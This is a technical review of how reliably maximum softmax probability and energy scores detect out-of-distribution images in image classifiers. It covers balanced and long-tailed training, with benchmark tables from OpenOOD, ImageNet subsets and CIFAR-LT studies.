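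Adding c(x) = E(x) to every logit turns the logits into log-probabilities. Their exponentials sum to 1, so the energy is zero for every image. The classifier is as accurate as before, but the energy detector's AUROC is 50%. This can happen by accident, because many programs output log-probabilities instead of logits. A NeurIPS reviewer suggested trying the energy score on "log score" outputs, and if that meant log-probabilities, the detector would have stopped working.

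Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues noted in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019), a year before the energy paper, that adding the same offset to all of an image's logits leaves an ordinary classifier unaffected but changes log p(x). They used this "extra degree of freedom hidden within the logits" to define a density. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (2018) contains an earlier form of the same point. It treats a classifier's output as the mean of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible class probabilities with one parameter α_y per class. The sum of these parameters, the precision, controls how concentrated the distribution is. If α_y = exp(f_y), the logarithm of the precision is exactly −E. The paper calls the precision "degenerate under standard cross-entropy training" because multiplying every α_y by the same factor leaves the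 mean unchanged.

Yixuan Li, a co-author of the energy paper, later published a counterexample to its density claim. Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, consider classes with normal distributions, equal priors and the same covariance. In one dimension, let the two classes have means of 2 and −2 and a variance of 1. The logits −½(x − 2)² and −½(x + 2)² give the correct class probabilities, and their −E is the true log density plus a constant. Multiplying out the squares gives a term −½x² in both logits. Without it, the logits are 2x − 2 and −2x − 2, and the class probabilities are the same:

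| x | MSP | −E, full logits | −E, linear logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (midway between the classes) | 50% | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| 2 (centre of a class) | 99.97% | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 8 (far outside both) | 100.00% | −18.00 | 14.00 |

Both sets of logits minimise the loss equally well. The point at 8 is clearly the most unusual under the full logits, but it has the highest −E of the three under the linear logits, which are the kind a network's last layer computes. So energy can fail far from the data, as MSP does in Hein and colleagues' theorem.

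*Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026), a paper on prediction sets, states the claim more carefully, saying that energy is linearly related to the negative log of the "model-implied data density". This is true by definition, since the model-implied density is exp(−E) divided by a constant, but that density may not resemble the actual density of the data. With the linear logits above, exp(−E) grows without limit, so no constant makes it integrate to 1 and the model-implied density doesn't exist.

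### What happens when a network learns the density

Grathwohl and colleagues trained their model, JEM, to fit the density as well as the labels. They split the joint likelihood into two parts,

log p(x, y) = log p(x) + log p(y|x)

and used cross-entropy for the second. For the first they generated artificial images from the model during training, then lowered the energy of real images and raised that of the generated ones. This fixes the offset, at least in principle. If energy worked because it tracked density, JEM's density should be the better detector. The AUROC figures below are for networks trained on CIFAR-10. Glow is a generative model that estimates density without being a classifier, and CelebA is a set of photographs of celebrities:

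| Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density, Glow | 5% | 55% | 57% |
| Density, JEM | 67% | 67% | 75% |
| MSP, JEM | 89% | 87% | 79% |
| MSP, ordinary classifier | 93% | 85% | 62% |
| Energy, ordinary classifier | 91% | 87% | 78% |

JEM's density did worse than its own MSP on all three datasets, and worse than the energy of a classifier that had never learned a density. A NeurIPS reviewer of the energy paper asked for an explanation, since JEM's log density is its −E shifted by a constant. The networks and training differed, and the energy paper notes that estimating normalised densities can be difficult and unstable, so JEM may have learned the density badly. Even so, the comparison makes it hard to credit energy's success to density. Glow scored only 5% against SVHN because its density was nearly always higher for house numbers than for the CIFAR-10 images it had been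 trained on, so even a score that follows an estimated density can be a poor detector.

Morteza and Li also tested a density-based score, GEM. It fits a normal distribution to the penultimate features of each class, with a shared covariance, and uses the resulting log density. On CIFAR-100, GEM lowered FPR95 from energy's 73.60 to 57.03. On CIFAR-10, FPR95 rose from 33.01 to 37.21, although AUROC improved from 91.88 to 93.23. The older Mahalanobis score, which uses only the distance to the nearest class centre and isn't a density, had an FPR95 of 57.01 on CIFAR-100 and 36.96 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-100 improvement therefore seems to come from using the features instead of the logits, and hardly at all from using a proper density.

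### Why energy still works

The loss leaves the offset undetermined, but training by gradient descent largely fixes it. For a training image with features h(x), the gradient for the weight vector w_y is h(x) multiplied by p_y − 1 if y is the correct class and by p_y otherwise. These multipliers add up to zero over the classes, so the sum of all the weight vectors keeps its initial value throughout training. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) proves that the components of this sum, one for each feature, are the only independent quantities that the classification layer conserves.

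The starting weights are small random numbers that mostly cancel, so their sum is small to begin with. Most training recipes also include weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) shows that it makes a conserved sum of this kind decay exponentially towards zero. The same reasoning applies to the biases. Now the average logit is

(1/K) Σ_y f_y(x) = (1/K) ((Σ_y w_y) · h(x) + Σ_y b_y)

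If both sums are close to zero, the average logit is close to zero for every image, known or unknown. The cancellation is exact for plain gradient descent but only approximate for optimisers such as Adam, which scale the step for each weight separately.

This changes what the energy score can be said to measure. The logits (10, 1, 0) and (5, −4, −5) have averages of 3.67 and −1.33, so one network with this property could not produce both. Averaging log p_y(x) = f_y(x) + E(x) over the classes gives

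−E(x) = (1/K) Σ_y f_y(x) − (1/K) Σ_y log p_y(x)

When the first term is near zero, −E depends only on the full set of softmax probabilities. It is high when the probabilities of the classes other than the predicted one are, on average, extremely small. In the earlier example, the eight classes unlike the truck each had a probability of about 0.00005%, while each class other than the predicted one for the unknown image had about 0.13%. MSP discards this difference because it keeps only the largest probability, although the full softmax output still contains it.

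The energy paper's temperature experiment is consistent with this account. As T increases, the ranking by −E approaches a ranking by the average logit, which should carry little information if training keeps it near zero. On CIFAR-10, raising T from 1 to 1,000 made FPR95 worse.

But a fixed offset doesn't turn energy into a density. In the example with two normal distributions, the linear logits 2x − 2 and −2x − 2 average −2 at every x, whereas the average of the full logits varies with x, so gradient descent leads to the linear version, which gives high scores far outside the data. It still gives a low score at x = 0, between the classes. Pearce and colleagues found that unfamiliar photographs tend to produce short feature vectors that point between the class weight vectors. Energy therefore usually gives these photographs low scores too. But an unknown image that activates the learned features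 more strongly than the training images do would score high and be mistaken for a known one.

Stray offsets may do more damage in graph networks, which classify the nodes of a network such as linked web pages. *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) studies a detector that averages each node's energy with its neighbours', so one extreme value affects the scores around it. The paper adds two training penalties, on variation in the sum of the logits and in the length of the logit vector. On the Cora dataset, with unknown nodes made by altering the links, FPR95 fell from 73.2 to 25.6. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) presents the method as an answer to the offset problem, but this result comes from using both penalties together, so it can't show how much the offset contributed.

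Burapacheep and Li try to restore the link between the energy score and density. They scale every feature vector to length 1, so no image can get a high score just by having long features, and assume that each class's features cluster around one direction in a bell-like shape, the von Mises–Fisher distribution. Under those assumptions, the energy score of the scaled features equals their log density, up to a scaling factor and a constant. Cross-entropy training doesn't guarantee that the features have this shape. The proof also requires equal class priors, as does the basic form of GEM. When the priors are unequal, Morteza and Li multiply each class's term in the sum by its prior, so that the score again follows the density of the training distribution.

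## How reliable are the two scores when classes are balanced?

On balanced training sets, MSP and the energy score are about equally reliable on average, but which one does better depends on the network and the kind of unknown input. The best evidence comes from OpenOOD v1.5, in which Zhang and colleagues ran every detector on the same networks and images. OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), a public leaderboard, argues that test set-ups were so inconsistent across more than 100 papers that it was unclear which methods work.

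### MSP and energy on the same networks

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 three times on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. They used an already trained ResNet-50 for the full set of 1,000 ImageNet classes. Classes are exactly equal in size within each CIFAR dataset and nearly equal in ImageNet.

For each CIFAR network, the near OOD images come from the other CIFAR dataset and Tiny ImageNet, and the far ones show handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For the ImageNet networks, the near images come from SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 other categories, and NINCO, a hand-picked set of 5,879. The far images are nature photographs from iNaturalist, textures, and a varied collection called OpenImage-O. The table gives AUROC in per cent:

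| Training set | Accuracy | Near, MSP | Near, energy | Far, MSP | Far, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.1 | 88.0 | 87.6 | 90.7 | 91.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.3 | 80.3 | 80.9 | 77.8 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet-200 | 86.4 | 83.3 | 82.5 | 90.1 | 90.9 |
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.0 | 75.9 | 85.2 | 89.5 |

Energy clearly outperforms MSP on far images for ImageNet (by 4.2 points) and CIFAR-100 (by 2.0 points). On near images, MSP is slightly ahead on three of the four training sets. The two scores are effectively tied on CIFAR-10, where the gaps are about half a point in each direction, no larger than the standard deviation of the energy results over the three training runs.

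A balanced CIFAR-10 classifier has a reference AUROC of about 88% on near images and 91% on far ones. For CIFAR-100, the figures are about 80% and 79%, and both scores do slightly worse on far images than on near ones. These figures are for a ResNet-18 and these test images. A fair measurement of any decline needs to compare balanced and unbalanced classifiers with the same architecture on the same unknown images.

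The tie on CIFAR-10 seems at odds with the 2020 energy paper, where energy's average FPR95 was 18 points lower than softmax's. The choice of test images explains some of the difference. Energy did especially well on the resized LSUN images in 2020, but Zhang and colleagues left these out of OpenOOD because obvious artefacts make them trivial to detect. The artefacts can't fully explain the difference, though, because energy also beat softmax by 19 points on Places365, which OpenOOD keeps. The network also changed, from a WideResNet to a ResNet-18.

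OpenOOD also reverses FPR95, measuring the share of known images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the unknown ones. The CIFAR-10 leaderboard scores that Xu and Yang list therefore can't be compared with the 2020 figures.

This reversed measure shows how many known images a strict detector would wrongly flag. Gursoy and Mansard (2026) repeated the ImageNet tests in *TriScore*, and their ResNet-50 averages match those of Zhang and colleagues. When set to catch 95% of near-OOD images, MSP wrongly flags an average of 66% of known images and energy flags 69%. For far-OOD images, the averages are 51% and 38%. Energy's advantage on far-OOD images is large enough to matter in practice, but neither score could catch nearly all near-OOD images without rejecting most known ones.

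### Transformers reverse the order

Gursoy and Mansard also tested three other ImageNet networks. RegNet is a convolutional network, like ResNet-50, while ViT-B/16 and Swin-T are transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. The averages below, again AUROC in per cent, include the maximum logit, a score that uses the largest logit by itself:

| Network | Near, MSP | Near, max logit | Near, energy | Far, MSP | Far, max logit | Far, energy |
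|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.0 | 76.5 | 75.9 | 85.2 | 89.6 | 89.5 |
| RegNet | 82.6 | 88.2 | 88.5 | 91.7 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 73.5 | 68.3 | 62.4 | 86.0 | 83.5 | 79.0 |
| Swin-T | 76.8 | 75.7 | 73.2 | 86.3 | 84.8 | 81.3 |

Energy beats MSP on RegNet by 5.9 points on near images and 4.0 on far ones, but loses on ViT-B/16 by 11.1 and 7.1. When the threshold is set to catch 95% of the far images on ViT-B/16, energy also flags 85% of the known images, compared with 52% for MSP.

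Because −E is the top logit plus a contribution from the other logits, the maximum logit score helps show where the difference between energy and MSP comes from. On the two convolutional networks, the maximum logit does about as well as energy, so energy's lead over MSP comes almost entirely from the size of the top logit. On the transformers, the maximum logit does worse than MSP, and adding the contribution from the other logits lowers performance further.

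With 1,000 classes, the smaller logits can together contribute more to the energy score than the top logit does. Suppose a known image gets a logit of 6 for its own class and 0 for the other 999. An unknown image gets a top logit of 5, and its other logits are split about evenly between +1 and −1. The known image has a higher MSP (29% against 9%) but a lower −E (7.25 against 7.43), because the 999 small terms contribute more to the sum of exponentials than the top one. If the top logits were 16 and 15 instead, the small terms would add almost nothing to the sum, and energy would rank the two images correctly.

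This would explain the transformer results if those networks produce small logits, which is plausible, but we would need to measure the logits to check. The table can't show that the architecture is responsible, because the networks also differ in how they were trained.

### The training recipe matters too

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, isolated the effect of training by keeping the architecture fixed. They collected 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different recipes and ran 21 post-hoc detectors on each against eight sets of unknown images.

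Averaged over the detectors, AUROC rose with classification accuracy up to about 76%, the level of the original ResNet-50, and then declined slightly. The decline is weak (a rank correlation of −0.08), so it is safer to conclude only that accuracy above this level does not improve detection. The kind of unknown input explained 34% of the variance in AUROC. The pairing of training recipe and detector explained another 21%, far more than either did alone.

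The most striking case is CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another and mixes their labels in proportion. A network trained with it reached 78.6% accuracy but an average AUROC of only 79.7% over the 21 detectors, compared with 75.9% accuracy and 88.9% AUROC for a network trained in the ordinary way. Krumpl and colleagues found that strong regularisation of this kind squeezes the maximum logits into a narrower range, where those of known and unknown images overlap more. Performance drops most for detectors that rely on the network's outputs.

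Other recipes improve detection. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, AugMix, which blends several altered copies of an image and keeps its label, raised the AUROC of MSP from 76.0% to 77.5% on near images and from 85.2% to 86.7% on far ones. An engineer who changes the training recipe to improve accuracy slightly should therefore test the detector again.

### Known images that the classifier finds difficult

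A balanced test also hides large differences among the known images. Krumpl and colleagues split these images by whether the network had classified them correctly. MSP's average AUROC against the unknown images was 90.7% for correctly classified images and 67.7% for misclassified ones.

The overall AUROC is the average of these two figures, weighted by the number of images in each group. If both figures stayed fixed, a network with 95% accuracy would have an overall AUROC of 89.6%, and one with 76% accuracy would have 85.2%. MSP's apparent ability to detect unknown images therefore depends partly on the classifier's accuracy on known images. KNN, a detector based on distances between features, was much less sensitive to misclassification, with an AUROC of 89.1% for correctly classified images and 84.0% for misclassified ones.

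Detectors also do worse when known objects look unfamiliar. Zhang and colleagues added three kinds of image to the known images in the ImageNet test: corrupted photographs, artistic renderings, and a newly collected set of ordinary photographs. They all show ImageNet classes, so the detector should accept them. The classifier's accuracy on the combined set was 54.4%, and the AUROC of MSP fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on near OOD images and from 85.2% to 72.3% on far ones. Most other detectors also lost more than ten points on near OOD images. The balanced reference levels therefore apply only when the known images in use look like those in training, and images from a camera in the field may not.

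### Apple leaves

Shah tested both scores on photographs of apple leaves taken in orchards, using a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on 8,527 leaf images. The images fall into five classes: scab (2,626), healthy (2,515), frog-eye leaf spot (1,731), rust (1,011) and powdery mildew (644). The imbalance ratio is about 4.1, and Shah sampled the rarer classes more often during training to compensate. The unknown images were cars, textures and flowers, with flowers as the near set.

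The classifier was good at its own task, but its softmax and energy scores were poor detectors. The last column shows the version with five separate yes-or-no outputs:

| Unknown images | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, energy | AUROC, separate outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 48.2 | 51.6 | 75.1 |
| Textures | 77.5 | 77.7 | 84.4 |
| Flowers | 41.5 | 40.4 | 79.4 |

On cars and flowers, both scores were close to chance or below it, and their FPR95 was above 94% on all three sets. Switching from MSP to energy gained 3.4 points on cars and 0.2 on textures but lost 1.1 on flowers, though Shah calls the switch a meaningful improvement. For MSP on flowers, Shah gives 58% in the discussion but 41.5% in the table. The two figures add up to roughly 100%, so one may have the sign of the score reversed, but MSP would be nearly useless on flowers with either.

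The same network's features separated flowers from leaves better than its outputs did. When Shah scored each flower image by its distance to the five nearest training images in feature space, AUROC was 81%. The features kept some of the information that distinguishes a flower from a diseased leaf, but the last layer, which only had to tell five leaf conditions apart, lost most of it.

These figures come from one small dataset, and Shah reports no repeated training runs. They still show that high accuracy and fairly even classes don't guarantee a working detector. Cars were nearly as hard to reject as flowers, even though people can easily tell a car from a leaf.

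*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) also compares the scores on narrow subjects, including satellite images and photographs of rocks. Energy had an AUROC 0.1 to 1.7 points higher than MSP in the comparisons on four of its datasets, but the reported spread around each average was larger than the gap. As with the apple leaves, AUROC depended far more on the subject than on which score was used. Both scores exceeded 94% in one comparison on satellite images but stayed below 70% on rocks.

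### How far ahead are newer detectors?

The largest gains over both scores are on ImageNet. SCALE rescales the penultimate features before computing the energy. In Gursoy and Mansard's ResNet-50 tests, it reached 81.4% on near images and 96.5% on far ones, which is 5.5 and 7.1 points above ordinary energy. Krumpl and colleagues compared 21 detectors across 56 ResNet-50 networks, and SCALE had the best average rank.

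On transformers, however, SCALE does much worse than MSP. On ViT-B/16, its average over near and far images was 67.0%, compared with 79.8% for MSP. CADRef, which compares an image's features with those typical of its predicted class, had the best average across all four networks. It scored 87.1%, compared with 82.3% for MSP and 80.7% for energy. GEN scored 86.2% without using the features. It replaces the top probability with a measure of how the probabilities are spread over the classes.

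Replacing MSP with another detector helps less on the small datasets. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, KNN reached 90.6% on near images and 93.0% on far ones, two to three points above MSP. The maximum logit was the best of their 20 post-hoc detectors on near images for CIFAR-100, at 81.1%, less than a point above MSP.

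## How much reliability is lost under long-tailed training?

In the most direct test so far, long-tailed training lowered the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability (MSP) from 85.9% to 72.3%. Wang and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and another on CIFAR-10-LT with an imbalance ratio of 100, then tested both on the same six sets of unknown images. They did the same with a second pair of networks, which learned during training to give high energy to a large collection of extra images standing in for unknown inputs. The figures are averages over the six sets, in per cent:

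| Network and measure | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-LT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP: AUROC | 85.86 | 72.28 | −13.58 |
| MSP: AUPR | 84.37 | 70.27 | −14.10 |
| MSP: known images flagged when it catches 95% of unknown ones | 52.52 | 66.07 | +13.55 |
| MSP: classification accuracy | 93.45 | 72.34 | −21.11 |
| Outlier-trained energy: AUROC | 96.59 | 89.31 | −7.28 |
| Outlier-trained energy: AUPR | 96.37 | 88.92 | −7.45 |
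| Outlier-trained energy: known images flagged when it catches 95% of unknown ones | 14.80 | 40.88 | +26.08 |
| Outlier-trained energy: classification accuracy | 93.07 | 74.68 | −18.39 |

With MSP, the share of wrongly ranked pairs of known and unknown images roughly doubled, from 14.1% to 27.7%. With the outlier-trained energy network, the share rose by only about half as many percentage points, but it roughly tripled, from 3.4% to 10.7%, because it started so low.

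Long-tailed training also increased false alarms. When set to catch 95% of the unknown images, the energy score wrongly flagged 148 of every 1,000 known images after balanced training and 409 after long-tailed training. For MSP, the number rose from 525 to 661, so it was already impractical at this setting after balanced training.

When Wang and colleagues trained a similar network six times on CIFAR-10-LT, its AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.27 points, so chance variation between training runs does not explain differences of this size.

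### Imbalance or too little data?

CIFAR-10-LT has 12,406 training images and CIFAR-10 has 50,000. Wang and colleagues did not train a network on a balanced set of 12,406 images, so their comparison can't separate the effect of class imbalance from the effect of less training data.

One side experiment used outlier exposure, which trains the network to spread its softmax probabilities evenly across the classes for each extra outlier image. AUROC was 96.7% on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, 93.1% on a version with an imbalance ratio of 50, and 89.9% on a version with a ratio of 100. The version with a ratio of 50 has about 14,000 images by the usual recipe, and the one with a ratio of 100 has 12,406. AUROC therefore fell 3.6 points when 72% of the images were removed, and another 3.2 points when only 11% of the remaining images were removed, so the number of images alone is unlikely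 to explain the loss. The second step also halved the smallest class, from 100 images to 50.

Some of the loss comes with the drop in accuracy. Krumpl and colleagues found an AUROC of 90.7% for correctly classified ImageNet images and 67.7% for misclassified ones. If these figures also held for CIFAR-10, a fall in accuracy from 93.45% to 72.34% would lower the overall AUROC from 89.2% to 84.3%, a loss of 4.9 points. The measured loss was nearly three times as large, so this rough calculation suggests that the extra classification errors explain only part of it. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that detectors trained on CIFAR-10-LT tend both to reject images from rare known classes and to accept unknown images as common ones.

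The energy figures also come from classifiers trained with extra images, and that training directly shapes the score being tested. We therefore can't apply the 7-point loss to the post-hoc energy score of an ordinary classifier, for which Wang and colleagues give no figures.

On two long-tailed datasets with more classes, MSP's AUROC was 61.0% (CIFAR-100-LT) and 53.8% (ImageNet-LT), the latter barely better than guessing. The outlier-trained energy network reached 71.1% and 64.8%. None of these networks has a counterpart trained on balanced data. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, MSP scored about 80% on near OOD images for balanced CIFAR-100 and 76% for ImageNet. The loss is therefore probably large, but those tests used different unknown images and much more training data.

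### Equal-sized subsets of ImageNet

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution Data through In-distribution Class Prior*, drew a balanced and a long-tailed training set with the same number of images from ImageNet and trained a classifier on each. They then tested four post-hoc detectors, including MSP and the ordinary energy score, on unknown images from iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. All four detectors did much worse after long-tailed training. This is the best evidence that imbalance itself harms detection, and that the post-hoc energy score is affected too. The paper shows the comparison only in bar charts, without the underlying numbers, so it establishes the direction of the effect better than its size.

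They give full figures for a series of seven long-tailed sets. Class sizes in these sets follow a Pareto curve,

p(x) = a / x^(a+1)

where x is a class's position along the curve and a is the tail index. Doubling x divides the class size by 2^(a+1), which is 8 for an index of 2 and 512 for an index of 8. A higher index therefore means a steeper fall from common classes to rare ones. The results below are for a ResNet-101, averaged over the four sets of unknown images:

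| Tail index | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, energy | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.44 | 62.12 | 87.95 | 89.65 |
| 3 | 66.83 | 64.62 | 88.37 | 89.72 |
| 4 | 66.44 | 63.55 | 89.16 | 91.44 |
| 5 | 65.89 | 64.68 | 90.36 | 91.26 |
| 6 | 64.65 | 63.63 | 90.50 | 92.20 |
| 7 | 61.49 | 60.47 | 94.23 | 94.85 |
| 8 | 60.03 | 59.93 | 95.44 | 95.30 |

From index 2 to index 8, AUROC fell by 6.4 points for MSP and 2.2 points for energy. MSP stayed within a point of its starting value up to index 5, then lost 4.6 points between indices 6 and 8. Energy fluctuated between indices 2 and 5, ending 2.6 points higher, and then fell at every step to index 8.

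FPR95 here is the share of unknown images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of known images, so random scores would give an FPR95 of 95%. Both scores are at that level at index 8, so neither is better than chance at rejecting unknown images with this threshold. An AUROC of 60% means the scores still contain some information, but it only helps at stricter thresholds, which reject more known images.

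The training set is already imbalanced at index 2, where the series starts, so the series understates the total loss. For a network trained on all of ImageNet, which is nearly balanced, Jiang and colleagues report an energy AUROC of 89.0% and an FPR95 of 48.8% on the same four sets. At index 2, the figures are 62.1% and 89.7%. The energy score's AUROC is 27 points lower at index 2 than on full ImageNet, and it falls by only two more points by the end of the series. Full ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, many times more than the subsets, and this difference in size probably accounts for much of the 27 points. The subsets may also differ in size from one index to the next.

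### Ten training sets instead of one

The series has just one training set per index. Jiang and colleagues also drew ten random sets at index 2 and ten at index 8, so that different classes became rare each time. The mean AUROC over the ten sets was:

| Unknown images | MSP, index 2 | MSP, index 8 | Energy, index 2 | Energy, index 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 72.6 | 65.2 | 67.4 | 54.0 |
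| SUN | 68.2 | 66.2 | 72.5 | 65.4 |
| Places | 64.8 | 59.8 | 67.3 | 58.7 |
| Textures | 50.6 | 46.9 | 43.2 | 37.1 |
| Average | 64.0 | 59.5 | 62.6 | 53.8 |

Here energy lost 8.8 points and MSP lost 4.5, whereas MSP lost more in the single-set series. Energy fell further than MSP on each of the four sets of unknown images. Energy was ahead of MSP on both scene datasets, SUN and Places, at index 2, but slightly behind on both at index 8.

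The ten-set averages deserve more weight because a single training set can be misleading. On SUN at index 8, the reported standard errors are 2.9 points for MSP and 3.7 for energy. With ten sets, a standard error of 3.7 implies that AUROC has a standard deviation of almost 12 points across individual sets. A two-point change in the single-set series, such as energy's early improvement, could easily be chance. Energy also did better on the index-8 set used in that series than over the ten sets, averaging 59.9% compared with 53.8%.

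MSP and energy both had an FPR95 of about 90% at index 2. At index 8, FPR95 rose to 94.0% for MSP and 97.3% for energy, so energy did worse than random scoring.

### Below 50% on textures

In the single-set series, energy's AUROC on Textures was between 40.7% and 46.3% at every index, and MSP's fell from 49.7% to 42.7%. These values are below 50%, so close-up photographs of surfaces tend to score higher than photographs of the known classes. At index 8, a threshold that accepts 95% of known images also accepts 98.8% of the textures with MSP and 98.1% with energy.

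Reversing the score would not fix this, because it would raise MSP's AUROC on Textures from 42.7% to 57.3% but lower it on SUN from 66.6% to 33.4%. An engineer doesn't know in advance which kind of unknown image the model will receive.

It is unclear how much of the texture problem comes from the long tail. The network trained on all of ImageNet had an energy AUROC of 86.8% on Textures, so something about the subsets causes the problem. In the ten-set averages, a steeper tail lowered AUROC by 3.6 points for MSP and 6.1 for energy, but both were already near or below 50% at index 2. The type of network also matters. On the index-8 set from the series, the much smaller MobileNet-V3 had an AUROC of 59.9% with MSP and 70.7% with energy.

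One possible explanation is that a large network with few examples per class relies more on surface patterns than on shapes, and the Textures dataset contains only surface patterns. Texture can also fool networks trained on plenty of balanced data, as the striped images did in Li and colleagues' tests.

Without Textures, MSP and energy also have the same average on ResNet-101. MSP falls from 72.0% to 65.8%, and energy falls from 69.3% to 65.8%.

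### Which score is higher after long-tailed training?

With ResNet-101, MSP has a higher average AUROC than energy at every tail index, although its lead shrinks from 4.3 points to 0.1. MSP is ahead at every index when the unknown images come from iNaturalist or Textures, but energy is ahead at every index when they come from SUN.

It also depends on the network. On the index-8 training set, the averages over the same four sets of unknown images were:

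| Network | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, energy | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 60.03 | 59.93 | 95.44 | 95.30 |
| ResNet-50 | 59.87 | 60.96 | 94.82 | 94.75 |
| MobileNet-V3 | 63.69 | 69.84 | 89.17 | 86.39 |

With MobileNet, the energy score beats the softmax score by 6.2 points, and its largest gain is on Textures. In balanced tests, which score did better also depended on the network, so the long tail is not the only reason the results disagree.

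Jiang and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 on near OOD images, and energy had an AUROC about two points higher than MSP in both tests. When the model was trained on an imbalanced CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 81.8% with MSP and 83.6% with energy. With the datasets swapped, the figures were 68.5% and 70.9%.

A wider comparison comes from Peng, Chen and Gu (2026), in *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?*. They took 22 networks trained on CIFAR-10-LT or CIFAR-100-LT, froze the weights, and computed several post-hoc scores on each. Six of the training methods, including Wang and colleagues' PASCL, were designed for long-tailed OOD detection. The seventh, PC-ERM, is ordinary cross-entropy training with a correction for the class priors. AUROC in per cent was:

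| Training method | CIFAR-10-LT, MSP | CIFAR-10-LT, energy | CIFAR-100-LT, MSP | CIFAR-100-LT, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PATT, with extra outlier images | 86.25 | 81.78 | 78.73 | 73.86 |
| AdaptOD, with extra outlier images | 67.36 | 66.72 | 59.85 | 67.22 |
| COCL, with extra outlier images | 88.21 | 89.75 | 71.03 | 73.46 |
| EAT, with extra outlier images | 79.57 | 78.29 | 62.97 | 68.04 |
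| PATT | 87.47 | 90.17 | 79.75 | 80.29 |
| PASCL | 83.53 | 87.08 | 70.74 | 76.20 |
| DARL | 83.78 | 77.20 | 68.54 | 62.17 |
| AdaptOD | 69.48 | 73.87 | 65.20 | 70.96 |
| COCL | 74.15 | 76.38 | 66.22 | 70.04 |
| EAT | 64.34 | 65.39 | 61.76 | 63.60 |
| PC-ERM | 81.32 | 85.06 | 67.96 | 73.44 |

Energy is higher than softmax for 16 of the 22 networks (7 of 11 on CIFAR-10-LT and 9 of 11 on CIFAR-100-LT). Its average lead is 0.6 points on CIFAR-10-LT and 2.4 points on CIFAR-100-LT. It also has a lower FPR95 for 17 of the 22 networks.

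Energy's advantage appears mainly in networks trained without the extra outlier images, where it is higher for 12 of 14. Both exceptions come from DARL, where MSP is ahead by more than six points. Among networks trained with the extra images, each score is higher for four of the eight. An ordinary long-tailed classifier is closer to the first group, and its closest match in the table is PC-ERM, where energy leads by 3.7 points on CIFAR-10-LT and 5.5 on CIFAR-100-LT.

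The 22 networks come from only seven training methods, so they are not 22 independent tests. None is an uncorrected cross-entropy classifier, and none has a counterpart trained on balanced data. The table therefore shows which score does better after long-tailed training, but not which lost less reliability.

Only Jiang and colleagues measured the change in both post-hoc scores over repeated training sets, and they found that energy lost about twice as much as MSP. Balanced ImageNet results are consistent with this. Zhang and colleagues found energy 4.3 points ahead of MSP on far OOD images with a balanced ResNet-50, whereas in the ten-set averages it was 1.4 points behind at index 2 and 5.7 behind at index 8. This comparison is only suggestive, because the ten-set averages came from a ResNet-101 and partly different unknown images. Energy can still be the better choice on many CIFAR networks,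 even if it loses more than MSP on ImageNet.

### The energy score still measures distance from an even spread

One of the side experiments by Jiang and colleagues helps explain what the energy score measures on these networks. They scored each image by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between an even spread over the K classes, u, and the softmax output, p. This is a measure of how far apart the two distributions are:

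KL(u‖p) = −log K − (1/K) Σ_y log p_y(x)

At a temperature of 1, −E equals the average logit minus the average log-probability, so

−E(x) = (1/K) Σ_y f_y(x) + KL(u‖p) + log K

If the average logit is the same for every image, the divergence and energy scores put the images in the same order. Gradient descent with weight decay should keep the average logit close to zero, and the results fit this prediction. Across all seven tail indices and all four sets of unknown images, the divergence's AUROC was within half a point of energy's. At index 5, for example, the average AUROC was 64.56% for the divergence and 64.68% for energy.

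On these networks, the energy score, like MSP, therefore gives the strongest sign of an unknown input when the predicted probabilities are spread evenly over the classes. This makes sense when the classes are equally common, but Jiang and colleagues argue that when they are not, the reference point should shift from an even spread towards the class priors.

The long tail doesn't necessarily destroy the information needed for detection. GradNorm, another post-hoc detector, measures the size of the gradient of this same divergence with respect to the network's weights. In the ResNet-101 series, its average AUROC rose from 68.5% at index 2 to 71.3% at index 8, where it was 11 points ahead of both MSP and energy. But GradNorm is not a safe replacement for them, because its AUROC was only 29.2% in the near OOD test on imbalanced CIFAR-10.

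### Why the studies' figures can't be combined

Reported AUROC figures for MSP after training on an imbalanced CIFAR-10 vary. Wang and colleagues report 72.3%, Jiang and colleagues 81.8%, and Peng and colleagues 81.3% for PC-ERM. The first figure is at least nine points lower than the others, but this doesn't mean that the detector was badly built.

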